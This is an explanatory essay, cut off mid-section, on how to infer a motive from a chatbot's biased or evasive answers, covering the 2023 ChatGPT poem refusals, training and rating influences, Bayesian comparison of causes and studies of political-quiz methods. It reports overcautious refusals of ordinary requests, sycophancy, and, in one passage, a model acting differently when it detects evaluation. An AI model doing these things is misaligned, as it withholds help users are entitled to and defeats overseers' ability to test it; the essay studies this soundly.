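# Inferring a motive from a language model's biased or evasive answers

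## What can shape a model's answer to a contested question

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now ask them contested questions, on which informed people disagree because of values, politics or unsettled evidence. Some answers are biased, meaning that they favour one side in a way that the merits of the case as presented don't justify. Others are evasive. The model may refuse to answer or say that it can't, change the subject, send the user elsewhere, or qualify every statement so heavily that the answer takes no position. People who collect such answers tend to attribute them to a single motive, usually partisanship, loyalty to a government or self-protection. They may be right, but many other causes can produce the same answers, and experiments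 are needed to tell them apart.

### The two poems

On 31 January 2023 Henry Brechter, managing editor of AllSides, a website that rates the political slant of news outlets, asked ChatGPT for a poem admiring Joe Biden and another admiring Donald Trump. ChatGPT wrote the first and declined the second. Brechter concluded in AllSides' *Biased AI?* that the model was biased in Biden's favour. A tweet about a similar pair of requests drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, and Elon Musk, who co-founded ChatGPT's developer OpenAI but had since cut ties with it, called the matter "a serious concern". He already had an explanation, having tweeted the previous December that training AI systems to be "woke" would have "deadly" consequences (Fortune, 2023).

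Semafor distinguished two charges by conservative critics. The first was that OpenAI's staff had deliberately installed guardrails against certain political requests, and the second was that they had programmed the remaining answers to lean left. Both charges attribute a partisan motive to people at the company. The headline of another news report, *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), instead attributed the motive to the program, with the phrase "a grudge against Trump".

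At least three other explanations fit the two poems. Semafor proposed that the people OpenAI hired to grade answers would have marked down incendiary text of any kind, and that because much of the internet's writing about Trump is vitriolic, the model may have learned to avoid his name as well. The model may instead have applied one of the graders' instructions unevenly. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (OpenAI, 2023) gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of the company's guidance, and a model that learns such a rule from examples can easily apply it to one president and not the other. The grading may also have had little to do with it. If the model's training text contains less admiring writing about Trump than about Biden, the model is less likely to write praise of Trump, which makes a refusal comparatively more likely.

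OpenAI said that its guidelines forbid graders from favouring any political group and that biases which emerge anyway "are bugs, not features". Semafor's sources added that the company never made a rule about Trump. These statements come from an interested party, and they concern what the staff intended rather than what the model learned.

The refusals don't settle the question either. In Brechter's, the stated reason was Trump's association with "divisive and controversial actions". The one that Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* quoted began with the model's lack of personal opinions and offered an "objective" poem instead. A user who posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Political Bias in ChatGPT* was told that praising Trump would "promote hate speech". In *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, the stated reason was a bar on political content, which should have ruled out the Biden poem too. The requests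 differed a little in wording, but hardly enough to explain four different reasons. A model generates the reason for a refusal the same way it generates a poem, so the reason need not describe what produced the refusal.

Brookings' *The politics of AI* reproduced the behaviour in mid-April 2023, but in early May found ChatGPT willing to write about Trump. The wider pattern has lasted longer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 disputed issues. The default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Llama Maverick won more approval from the liberal side on average. Grok 4.1's answers did not, and on a few issues most of the models won more approval from the conservative side.

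### From training text to a finished answer

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage can tilt the result. In pre-training, the model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next piece of it. The product is a base model, which can only continue text. For a prompt x it gives a whole answer y the probability

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

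where y₁, y₂ and so on are the successive pieces. Everything after the opening depends on the opening. The Trump answer that Fox Business quoted began "I'm sorry" and the Biden poem began "A leader", and once the model has produced either phrase the rest more or less follows.

Training text is not politically balanced. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training sets of three models whose data are public. Well over 90 per cent of the documents had no clear leaning, but among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by ratios from 1.66 to about 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text correlated strongly with those the models expressed (r = 0.88). Eight is a small number of issues, and the correlation does not show that a different mix of text would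 have produced different stances. Governments can also shape the text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced state-coordinated media from open training collections through pre-training experiments to commercial systems. An answer favourable to a government may therefore result partly from that government's media, whatever the developer intended.

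Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations. Then people compare pairs of answers, and developers commonly use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. In the usual form, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that a lead of one point means a preference about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and learn from the comparisons directly.) If raters liked polite refusals slightly better than risky verse, the assistant may end up refusing often, although nobody decided that it should. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it gave reviewers guidance on a few categories of output and relied on the model to generalise from their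 feedback to everything else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview which Brookings quotes that the bias of the raters was the one that made him most nervous.

The developer, or a company that has built a product on the model, also places a system prompt before the user's message, with instructions on tone, role and forbidden subjects. Separate programs, such as OpenAI's Moderation API or Meta's Llama Guard, may screen the question or the answer, and a refusal that comes from such a filter reveals little about the model. The software also draws each piece of the answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can receive different answers. When Brookings gave GPT-4 the same statement about prosecuting shoplifters several times, it sometimes replied "Support" and sometimes "Not support". This randomness can look like partisanship. If a model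 refused half of all requests for poems about presidents, whoever the president was, one in four users who tried each name once would see it refuse to write a poem about Trump but write one about Biden. Several outlets did get this result in 2023, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it, but many screenshots of biased answers show a single try.

### Cause, disposition and motive

A cause of an answer is anything that, if changed while everything else stayed fixed, would change how often the answer occurs. The name in the request was a cause in this sense, because reporters got a poem when they replaced "Trump" with "Biden" and left the other words alone. Running the model again with one feature changed is a counterfactual test. The feature here was the referent, meaning the country, party or person that a request is about. OpenAI's guidance to its graders may also have been a cause, but only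 OpenAI could have tested this, by training the model again with different guidance.

A disposition is a stable tendency that a model shows across many situations, so two poems cannot establish one. If ChatGPT tended to withhold praise from anyone who attracts bitter commentary online, it would also have declined to write an admiring wedding toast to Trump, or poems praising the most hated figures on the left. Brechter tried a few more names and found it "hard to tell where the tech draws the line".

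A motive is a more specific cause, a disposition toward some outcome that explains why the model answers as it does and predicts what it would do if circumstances changed. Suppose the refusals came from a motive to damage Trump's chances at the polls. Then the model's answers should depend more on the poem's effect than on its tone. It should agree to write a gushing tribute to Trump for a Democratic campaign that plans to use it to put off undecided voters, and it should refuse to write an insulting poem that Trump's own campaign wants for a fund-raising letter. A model that has only learned to avoid putting praise next to Trump's name would refuse the tribute and write the insulting poem. Swapping one president for another, as the reporters did, cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

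Under this definition, a partisan engineer would be a cause of the model's answers, and the model could serve the engineer's wishes without being disposed toward any election result. The definition also doesn't require feelings or consciousness. Brookings observed that chatbots have no "views" in the human sense, and Semafor observed that ChatGPT could not care about politics. Both may well be correct, but we can't predict from either observation what the model would write for the two campaigns.

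### Twelve possible causes and what each predicts

A proposed cause is useful to an investigator only if it predicts something that the other proposed causes do not. The table gives one such prediction for each cause. In the table, "belief" means whatever internal state makes the model treat a request as a test.

| Possible cause | How it would shape the answer | What one should then observe |
|---|---|---|
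| Slant in the training text | The model writes as most of its sources wrote | The base model already leans the same way, most of all on topics where its text is most one-sided |
| Raters' preferences | Raters reward one side's answers, or timid ones | The lean grows during training on ratings, and the reward model scores mirror-image answers unequally |
| Explicit developer policy | The developer writes a rule and trains the model to follow it | Answers track the wording of the rule and change after the developer revises it |
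| Legal requirements | A government obliges the developer to shape answers | The same developer's versions for different jurisdictions answer differently |
| System prompt | Instructions ahead of the user's message steer the model | The pattern disappears when someone runs the same model without those instructions |
| Filter outside the model | A separate program blocks the question or the answer | Refusals share one fixed wording, follow trigger words and may cut off an answer midway |
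| Missing knowledge | The model has seen little or outdated text on the matter | Plain factual questions on the matter fail too, and supplying documents repairs the answer |
| General caution | The model avoids whatever resembles a risky request | Risky-sounding requests with no political content meet the same refusal |
| Agreement with the user (sycophancy) | The model agrees with or flatters the user beyond what the facts support | The answer turns round when the user professes the opposite view |
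| Belief that the request is a test or a trick | The model treats the question as an exam or a trap | The model answers freely when the same question comes up inside an ordinary task |
| Language of the prompt | Text in each language brings its own slant | A faithful translation of the request changes the stance |
| Evidence that really is lopsided | One side has the better of the facts | The lean follows the evidence from issue to issue, including issues where it helps the other party |

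Several factors usually shape a model's answer at once. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) gave two American and two Chinese models 36,000 writing requests each on 60 political issues, half in English and half in Chinese. They measured how far the mix of favourable, neutral and critical answers shifted, on a scale where zero means no shift. Changing the language shifted the mix by 0.066 on average, and changing the developer's country shifted it by 0.056. An observer who tested only one of these factors would have found a real effect but probably attributed too much of the models' behaviour to it.

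A developer can deliberately change some of a model's answers while others still reflect earlier influences, as happened with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised a fix, and a day later a new version named low fertility instead. This is about as direct as evidence of intent gets. Yet Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok had moved to the right on one political quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on another.

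Law and policy are easier to check where a government or a company publishes its rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people and changed the document where they disagreed with it. Because revisions are dated, outsiders can check whether the models' answers change when the text does. In the United States, a July 2025 order limits federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality". Brookings looked for a matching shift to the right among mainstream chatbots and found one only in Grok, though a company could comply by changing only the version it sells to agencies. Legal requirements may also explain why Chinese-developed models refuse to answer questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

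A model may also give a wrong or evasive answer because it lacks knowledge, an explanation that is easy to overlook. In half of 40 tests by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, ChatGPT made a mistake, would not answer or reached a different conclusion from the human checkers. PolitiFact described the free version as "frozen in time". A critic who attributed all of these failures to politics would have been wrong about some, which came from missing knowledge.

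The last row of the table concerns whether there is any bias to explain. Stray and colleagues studied only disputes about values, asking for instance whether people favour carbon taxes, and left out factual questions such as whether the climate is changing. A one-sided answer to a factual question may follow from the evidence, and then it is not biased in the sense used here, even if it pleases one party.

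### Evasion as a chosen policy

A developer may also want the model to evade. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral, since even silence helps the stronger side, but that developers can approximate neutrality to varying degrees. They list eight techniques for doing so, and the first two are refusal and avoidance. They use "avoidance" to mean giving a related reply that doesn't directly answer the question, which makes it a form of deflection. For example, a model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might reply that schools serve children between 5 and 18.

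Both techniques withhold information that users may need. If a model refuses only on one side, it is biased overall, even if each refusal is harmless by itself. Fisher and colleagues describe a separate standard, uniform neutrality, under which a model should express similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. ChatGPT's handling of the two poem requests fails this standard. It would have passed if it had declined both, but then users would have received no poem.

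Stray and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which the best answer wins the most approval from both camps while keeping the two levels of approval close. A refusal can be free of slant and still do badly by this standard. In their study, short answers that gave each side a paragraph lost, on average, less than 10 per cent in approval compared with answers that agreed with the reader. A developer can therefore avoid taking sides without making the model evasive, and one who chooses evasion may have other reasons, such as fear of bad publicity.

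Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's evasion is deliberate or accidental. Fisher and colleagues put 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to several models, expecting direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided 16.7 per cent of them and answered another 68.8 per cent with a range of viewpoints. The researchers thought the likely reason was Anthropic's emphasis on safety in training. Brookings later found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused quiz questions its predecessor had answered, and suggested that Anthropic might have added safeguards. Both guesses are sensible, but they infer a cause from behaviour, as the critics of 2023 did, and need the same checking.

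### The order of the work

The checks work best in a certain order, because an early mistake undermines the later steps. An investigator first establishes that there is a pattern by asking each question repeatedly and in opposite wordings. Brookings used a forced choice, a format in which the model must pick one of a few listed answers. The model answered "Not support" both when the statement called a universal basic income good policy and when it called it bad policy. Anyone who had asked only once would have tried to explain an opinion the model did not hold.

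If the pattern holds, the investigator varies the request by changing its referent, its language, its format or the view the user professes, one at a time. This rules out many rows of the table with little effort, and anyone with access to the chatbot can do it. Tracing the pattern to a stage of training requires the base model, the later versions and preferably the reward model. Examining the model's internal workings requires its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers search the activations for a direction, a line in the space of activations along which some property varies, such as how close the model is to refusing. They can then try steering, which means adding or removing that direction while the model runs, to see whether the answers change.

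By this point, the investigator may know the causes of several patterns, such as refusals about one politician and flattering answers about another. The next step is to test whether these patterns share a common cause, and whether that cause is a disposition of the model. The last step is to test for a motive by changing what an answer would bring about while keeping its subject and tone the same, as when a Democratic campaign requests a tribute to Trump for its own purposes.

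## Why the same answers fit several motives

By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a refusal supports partisanship over timidity as the motive only if a partisan model would be more likely to refuse than a timid one. People usually think of such explanations after seeing the answer, so each explanation makes the answer likely, and the answer does little to show which one is right.

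### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot for an article criticising the government of a real country, and the chatbot refuses. Suppose too that exactly one of three causes is at work: a restriction specific to that country, general caution about political attacks, or a filter outside the model. Before seeing the refusal, an investigator gives these causes probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. She also estimates how often each cause would lead to a refusal. All the numbers are invented. Bayes' rule is

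P(cause | answer) = P(cause) × P(answer | cause) / P(answer),

where P(answer) is the sum of the products P(cause) × P(answer | cause) over the three causes. For the refusal, the products are 0.24, 0.35 and 0.18, which add up to 0.77. Dividing each product by 0.77 gives the probabilities after the refusal.

| Cause | Before any answer | Chance of refusing for the real country | After the refusal | Chance of answering for a fictional country | After both answers |
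|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-specific restriction | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| General caution | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Outside filter | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The refusal barely changes the investigator's view. It raises the odds of a country-specific restriction, rather than caution, by a factor of only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The investigator then sends the same request with the name of a fictional country, and the chatbot writes the article. This raises the same odds by a factor of seven, because she estimates that a cautious model would seldom write it.

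Her conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of 0.1. A model might be cautious about politics in general and still treat an attack on an imaginary government as harmless fiction. If such a model would write the article half the time, the restriction ends at a probability of 0.42 and caution at 0.44, so the extra request doesn't settle which explanation is right. Experiments that swap the referent in requests to real models can replace such guesses with measured rates.

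The 0.65 is the probability of the restriction, not of a motive. The restriction could be a disposition to protect that government, or a rule that the model learned from examples and applies whatever the effect on the government. Suppose the investigator had divided the 0.3 into 0.1 for the protective disposition and 0.2 for the rule. Both predict the two answers equally well, so the rule stays twice as probable, at 0.44 against 0.22 for the disposition. That ratio won't change however many requests she sends for which both predict the same answer. She needs a request for which they predict different answers, like the Trump campaign's request for an insulting poem. For example, the government's own press office could ask for a sample attack to rehearse its replies, which only a model with the protective disposition should write.

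### When several causes act together

A chatbot can be cautious in general, have a restriction on one country and run behind a filter, all at the same time. To allow for this, let each cause be present or absent independently of the others, with the same probabilities as before, and give each cause that is present the same chance as before of producing a refusal. The chatbot answers only if every cause fails to stop it, so

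P(refusal) = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.59.

After a refusal, the probability is 0.45 that a restriction is present, 0.68 that general caution is present, and 0.32 that a filter is present. These add up to more than 1 because more than one cause can be present at once. The probability that at least two are present is 0.40, but the earlier calculation assumed this was impossible.

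Schupbach and Glass (2017) argue in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity* that hypotheses often compete without contradicting each other. Their computer simulations show that investigators who treat such hypotheses as mutually exclusive leave out some that may be true. Henderson (2022) points out in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses* that a hypothesis naming several causes seems to entail the hypothesis that names only one of them. "There is a restriction" follows from "there is a restriction and a filter", so it can never be the less probable of the two. For the two to compete, the first has to be narrowed to "there is a restriction and no other cause". In the example, this narrower claim has a probability of 0.16, against 0.45 for a restriction with or without other causes. Critics of chatbots often give evidence for the broader claim and then assert the narrower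 one.

Now suppose the company confirms that it runs a filter. If causes can coexist, the probability of a restriction falls from 0.45 to 0.31, just above the 0.30 it had before anyone asked the chatbot anything. If only one cause could be at work, it would fall to zero. The filter almost fully explains the refusal, so the refusal is now only weak evidence of a restriction, but a restriction is still possible. In probability theory this is called explaining away.

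Psychologists have studied the same pattern in everyday judgement. According to the discounting principle, which the social psychologist Harold Kelley set out in the early 1970s, people give a cause less weight when other possible causes are present. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) illustrates this with a wet lawn. The owner credits a new sprinkler system, then reads in the morning paper that it rained overnight. Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish explaining away, in which confidence in the original cause returns to its level before the lawn was found wet, from strict discounting, in which it falls below that level. Rain doesn't make sprinklers less likely to run, so the owner has no obvious reason to become less confident in the sprinklers than before seeing the wet lawn.

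How much confidence in one cause should fall when another is confirmed depends on four things, which Khemlani and Oppenheimer take from earlier work by Morris and Larrick: how common the cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, how many alternatives there are, and whether the causes tend to occur together. With chatbots, causes can occur together often enough that finding one raises confidence in another. For example, a company that answers to a government may well install a filter and also train in a restriction. If four in five models with a filter also had a restriction, while the overall share of models with a restriction stayed at 0.3, learning that a model has a filter would raise the probability that it has a restriction from 0.51 to 0.81.

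Pirok (1983), in *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*, wrote that numerous studies supported Kelley's discounting principle. Some of that support came from how researchers asked the question. In a 1998 review that Khemlani and Oppenheimer discuss, McClure objected that many experiments used a single scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so participants could give more weight to one only by giving less to the other. Many of the effects disappeared once researchers changed the scale, although Khemlani and Oppenheimer still consider discounting pervasive. Asking whether a chatbot is biased or merely cautious makes the same mistake, because a chatbot could be both.

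In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (1977), Shaklee and Fischhoff proposed that people look for causes only until they have enough to explain an event, then ignore the rest. In their final experiment, this tendency weakened when participants were more motivated and had to confront their own discounting. In a dispute about a chatbot, a critic who finds a slanted instruction may not check whether the model also lacks knowledge, and a developer who finds a faulty filter may not check for slant.

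### Why complete knowledge of behaviour would not reveal a goal

Even an investigator who could see everything a model would write in every possible situation could not work out what the model was aiming at without further assumptions. This follows from a result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018). The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer from an agent's behaviour which outcomes it favours. Its focus is on people, but the core of the proof applies to anything that selects actions.

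An agent's policy, π, specifies what the agent does in each situation s. A reward function R gives every action a in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It represents how the agent pursues what it wants, including its skill, its false beliefs and its blunders. An explanation of the behaviour is a pair (p, R) such that

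p(R) = π.

The investigator observes only the model's behaviour, π. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces exactly π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For example, a chatbot that shields a government in all its answers could have a reward function that favours opposing that government and a planner that fails to maximise it.

Preferring the simplest pair that fits does not rule out the pairs below, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Given a program for any fitting pair, a little extra code applies p to R and obtains π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. A few lines of code are also enough to construct each of the degenerate pairs from π, so they are among the simplest that fit.

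| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for every action | The chatbot has no aim and simply answers as it does |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | The chatbot wants each answer it gives, for that answer's own sake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | The chatbot wants to avoid each answer it gives, and always does the worst it can |

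The greedy planner p_g fits because the highest-scoring action under R_π is, by construction, the one that π takes. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, and this works for every pair. If −p is the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Behaviour that fits a chatbot competently helping a government also fits one that wants to harm the government but always does the opposite of what would harm it. The two explanations are about equally simple, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either, even if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

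These results assume a reasonable programming language, one in which the constructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair for a human being is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every human bias. They argue for this but don't prove it, and it may not hold for language models. The weaker result is already a problem here, because it means we can't distinguish even a goal from its opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

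The pair (p_π, 0) describes an agent that has no aim and has merely learned to act in certain ways. This is absurd for a person, since everyone knows that people want things, but it is a serious hypothesis for a chatbot. Anyone who proposes a motive for a chatbot's answers has to show that the motive explains them better.

Investigators usually have to compare explanations that agree only on the answers collected so far, unlike the pairs in the theorem, which predict the same behaviour in every situation. For example, the protective disposition and the learned rule predict different responses to the press office's request. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses this more practical problem. It examines which actions remain possible for an agent in a changed environment, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain.

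To infer a goal from behaviour, an investigator needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that an agent doesn't systematically work against itself. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives. Users probably rely on the same assumptions when they attribute a motive to a chatbot, but these may be wrong for a program that learned to write from millions of people with different aims.

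### What the weights and the training history add

The theorem assumes that the investigator sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent would help. Alice, a poker player with a full house, calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the one hand that beats hers. The paper gives a short program for each motive. The money-seeking program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read Alice's program would know what she wanted, provided that labels such as "card estimate" mean what they appear to mean.

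A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, have no labels, so researchers have to supply them, and many sets of labels may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole computation alone, and each part had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as logical steps. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In further tests, the number of explanations grew steeply with the size of the network but fell as the researchers trained it on more tasks, up to four. Méloux and colleagues stress that their networks are toys. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to guess how the result would scale.

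*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated maps between a network's activations and the steps of an algorithm, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In its experiments, such maps achieved a perfect match even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The problem does not arise if the maps must be linear. Access to the weights can therefore narrow the range of explanations, but only if researchers accept an assumption about how models encode information.

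Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raise a related objection to steering: many directions change a model's output in nearly the same way. In two small models, adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering direction made a negligible difference on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually has little to do with the property in question. The result therefore doesn't show that a direction with a different meaning would have worked equally well.

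Training records can also help show how the answers came about. If refusals about one country began with the first version that the developer trained on a rule about that country, the rule is a likely cause. Retraining the model without the rule could confirm this. Even then, the developer would not know what the model had learned from the rule. Rewarding refusals about a country could strengthen a habit of avoiding the country's name, a learned rule against criticising it or a disposition to protect its government. The ratings used in training are similarly ambiguous. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that many different reward functions can explain the same set of preferences.

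### The case for one motive, and the problem of exceptions

A single motive can still be the best explanation. Ng and Russell introduced the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 2000. In a passage quoted by *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wrote that a reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". For example, someone who knows only that a chess player wants to win can predict a great deal about the player's moves. Armstrong and Mindermann accept Ng and Russell's point and add that a reward function usually describes a task more robustly than a policy does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes the general point that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them.

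Another invented calculation shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose that a chatbot refuses to criticise a government, praises its economic record, deflects questions about its prisons and writes harsh satire about its rivals. Each pattern would have a probability of 0.8 if the model were disposed to protect the government, but only 0.2 if it were not, because a separate cause would then have to produce each one. An investigator who initially gave the disposition a probability of 0.05 should now give it about 0.93, since four separate causes are unlikely to coincide. The investigator could also use the disposition to predict answers that nobody has collected yet, such as those about the government's courts or elections, whereas four separate causes would give little guidance about them. Such predictive success is the main attraction of the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel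 Dennett's term for treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires.

The calculation assumes that the four patterns would be independent if the model had no such disposition. They would not be independent if they all came from one body of state-controlled training text. Statistical tests might detect this common cause, but it could produce the patterns without the model being disposed toward any outcome.

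Exceptions count against a motive as strongly as successes count for it. Suppose the investigator tries four more topics and gets even-handed answers on all of them. Each answer has a probability of 0.2 if the model has the disposition and 0.8 if it doesn't, so the probability of the disposition drops from 0.93 back to 0.05. Someone who favours the motive can qualify it by saying that the model protects the government except on trade, in French, when the user is a student, and in poems. Each qualification makes the motive fit the answers again but adds an assumption, so a motive with four exceptions has five parts, one more than an explanation that uses four separate causes.

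In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, "protect the government" is a short reward function, but the planner has to include the exceptions, which are the cases where the model fails to act on that reward. The explanation looks simple only if the planner is left out. The separate causes often require no new assumptions, because every chatbot has training text and post-training, and many have system prompts and filters, whether or not the model also has a motive.

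Testing may itself produce some of the exceptions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model can tell it is being evaluated, its behaviour may not be enough to identify its objectives. A model with a disposition to protect a government might then give even-handed answers to investigators and slanted ones to everyone else. But this explanation could defend any proposed motive against any contrary evidence, so it should carry weight only if its proponents say in advance which requests the model will recognise as tests.

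## Checking that there is a stable pattern to explain

Bayes' rule takes the answer as given, but a chatbot may agree with a statement in one wording and disagree with it in another that means the same thing. If its lean depends on the wording, the test has partly produced that lean, so partisanship or loyalty can't be the whole explanation. The first step is therefore to check whether the bias or evasion persists when the test changes.

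### Forced choice and open answers

Many early claims about the politics of chatbots rested on the Political Compass Test, an online quiz designed for people. It has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian).

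Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, raised an objection that later researchers have had to answer. They found 12 papers that had given the quiz to language models, and ten of these used prompts meant to force the model to choose one of the four answers. They then gave ten models only the statements and the options, without this instruction. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8 per cent of the statements. Of 100 answers that made no valid choice, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion. The model argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused outright in only 6. Forcing a choice would have turned many two-sided answers into one-sided ones.

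How the prompt forced a choice also mattered. The Llama 2 models picked an option when simply instructed to, but stopped doing so when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which usually complied, then received ten slightly different wordings of the opening question. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to state its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the statements, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own chart for the 2020 election. Across the ten versions, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14.

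Finally, the researchers asked the same two models for open answers, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5's usual position changed on 19 statements and Mistral's on 23. All of these changes were from agreement to disagreement, which suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed with statements in general.

Reversing the statement helps to separate a readiness to agree from a political lean. Suppose a model agrees with a statement at rate a and with its opposite at rate b. In a simple model,

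a = ½ + t + l and b = ½ + t − l,

where t is the tendency to agree with any statement and l is the lean toward this one. It follows that

l = (a − b)/2 and t = (a + b − 1)/2.

If a model agreed with a statement 80 per cent of the time and with its opposite 60 per cent of the time, l would be 0.1 and t would be 0.2, so most of its apparent support would be a habit of saying yes. When Brookings' model answered "Not support" to both versions of the question about basic income, l was zero. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Hartmann and colleagues used negated versions of the quiz statements. GPT-3.5 still came out as left-libertarian but was much closer to the centre, so only part of its lean depended on whether the statements were negated.

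GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart in all ten wordings, and on some statements they gave the same answer however the researchers asked. The experiments therefore don't show that chatbots have no political lean, though the objection is sometimes taken to mean this. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which concern a model's behaviour in a particular setting. An investigator following this advice would check each statement separately and try to explain only the answers that stay the same across wordings, much as one study of geopolitical bias applies a consistency filter.

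### What later studies of the quiz found

Researchers still use the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it by citing Rozado's 2024 finding that models lean the same way on a range of political questionnaires. This is good evidence that the lean doesn't come from the choice of statements in one quiz. But if the questionnaires all force a choice, their agreement can't show that the lean would also appear in open-ended answers.

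Results on other tasks are less consistent. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, which one would not expect from a model that treated left-wing positions as neutral. They conclude that a single left–right scale is not enough. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, warn that assigning a model a persona, another common method, may also distort its answers.

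Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, measured which parts of the procedure change the scores. They used four small open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They made eight further versions of each model by fine-tuning it (training it a little more) on a different specialised dataset each time. Four of the datasets were political, such as news articles and voters' conversations with chatbots about politics, and four were neutral, such as film reviews and mathematics problems.

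Each version took the quiz in Röttger and colleagues' ten wordings and under eight combinations of decoding settings: temperature (how random the choice of each piece of text is), top-k (how many candidates for the next piece are considered) and the number of beams (how many possible continuations the software compares). Of the 4 × 9 × 10 × 8 = 2,880 planned runs, 2,693 produced a full set of answers.

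The main statistical method was analysis of variance, which compares how much scores differ between groups of runs with how much they differ within each group:

F = variance between groups / variance within groups.

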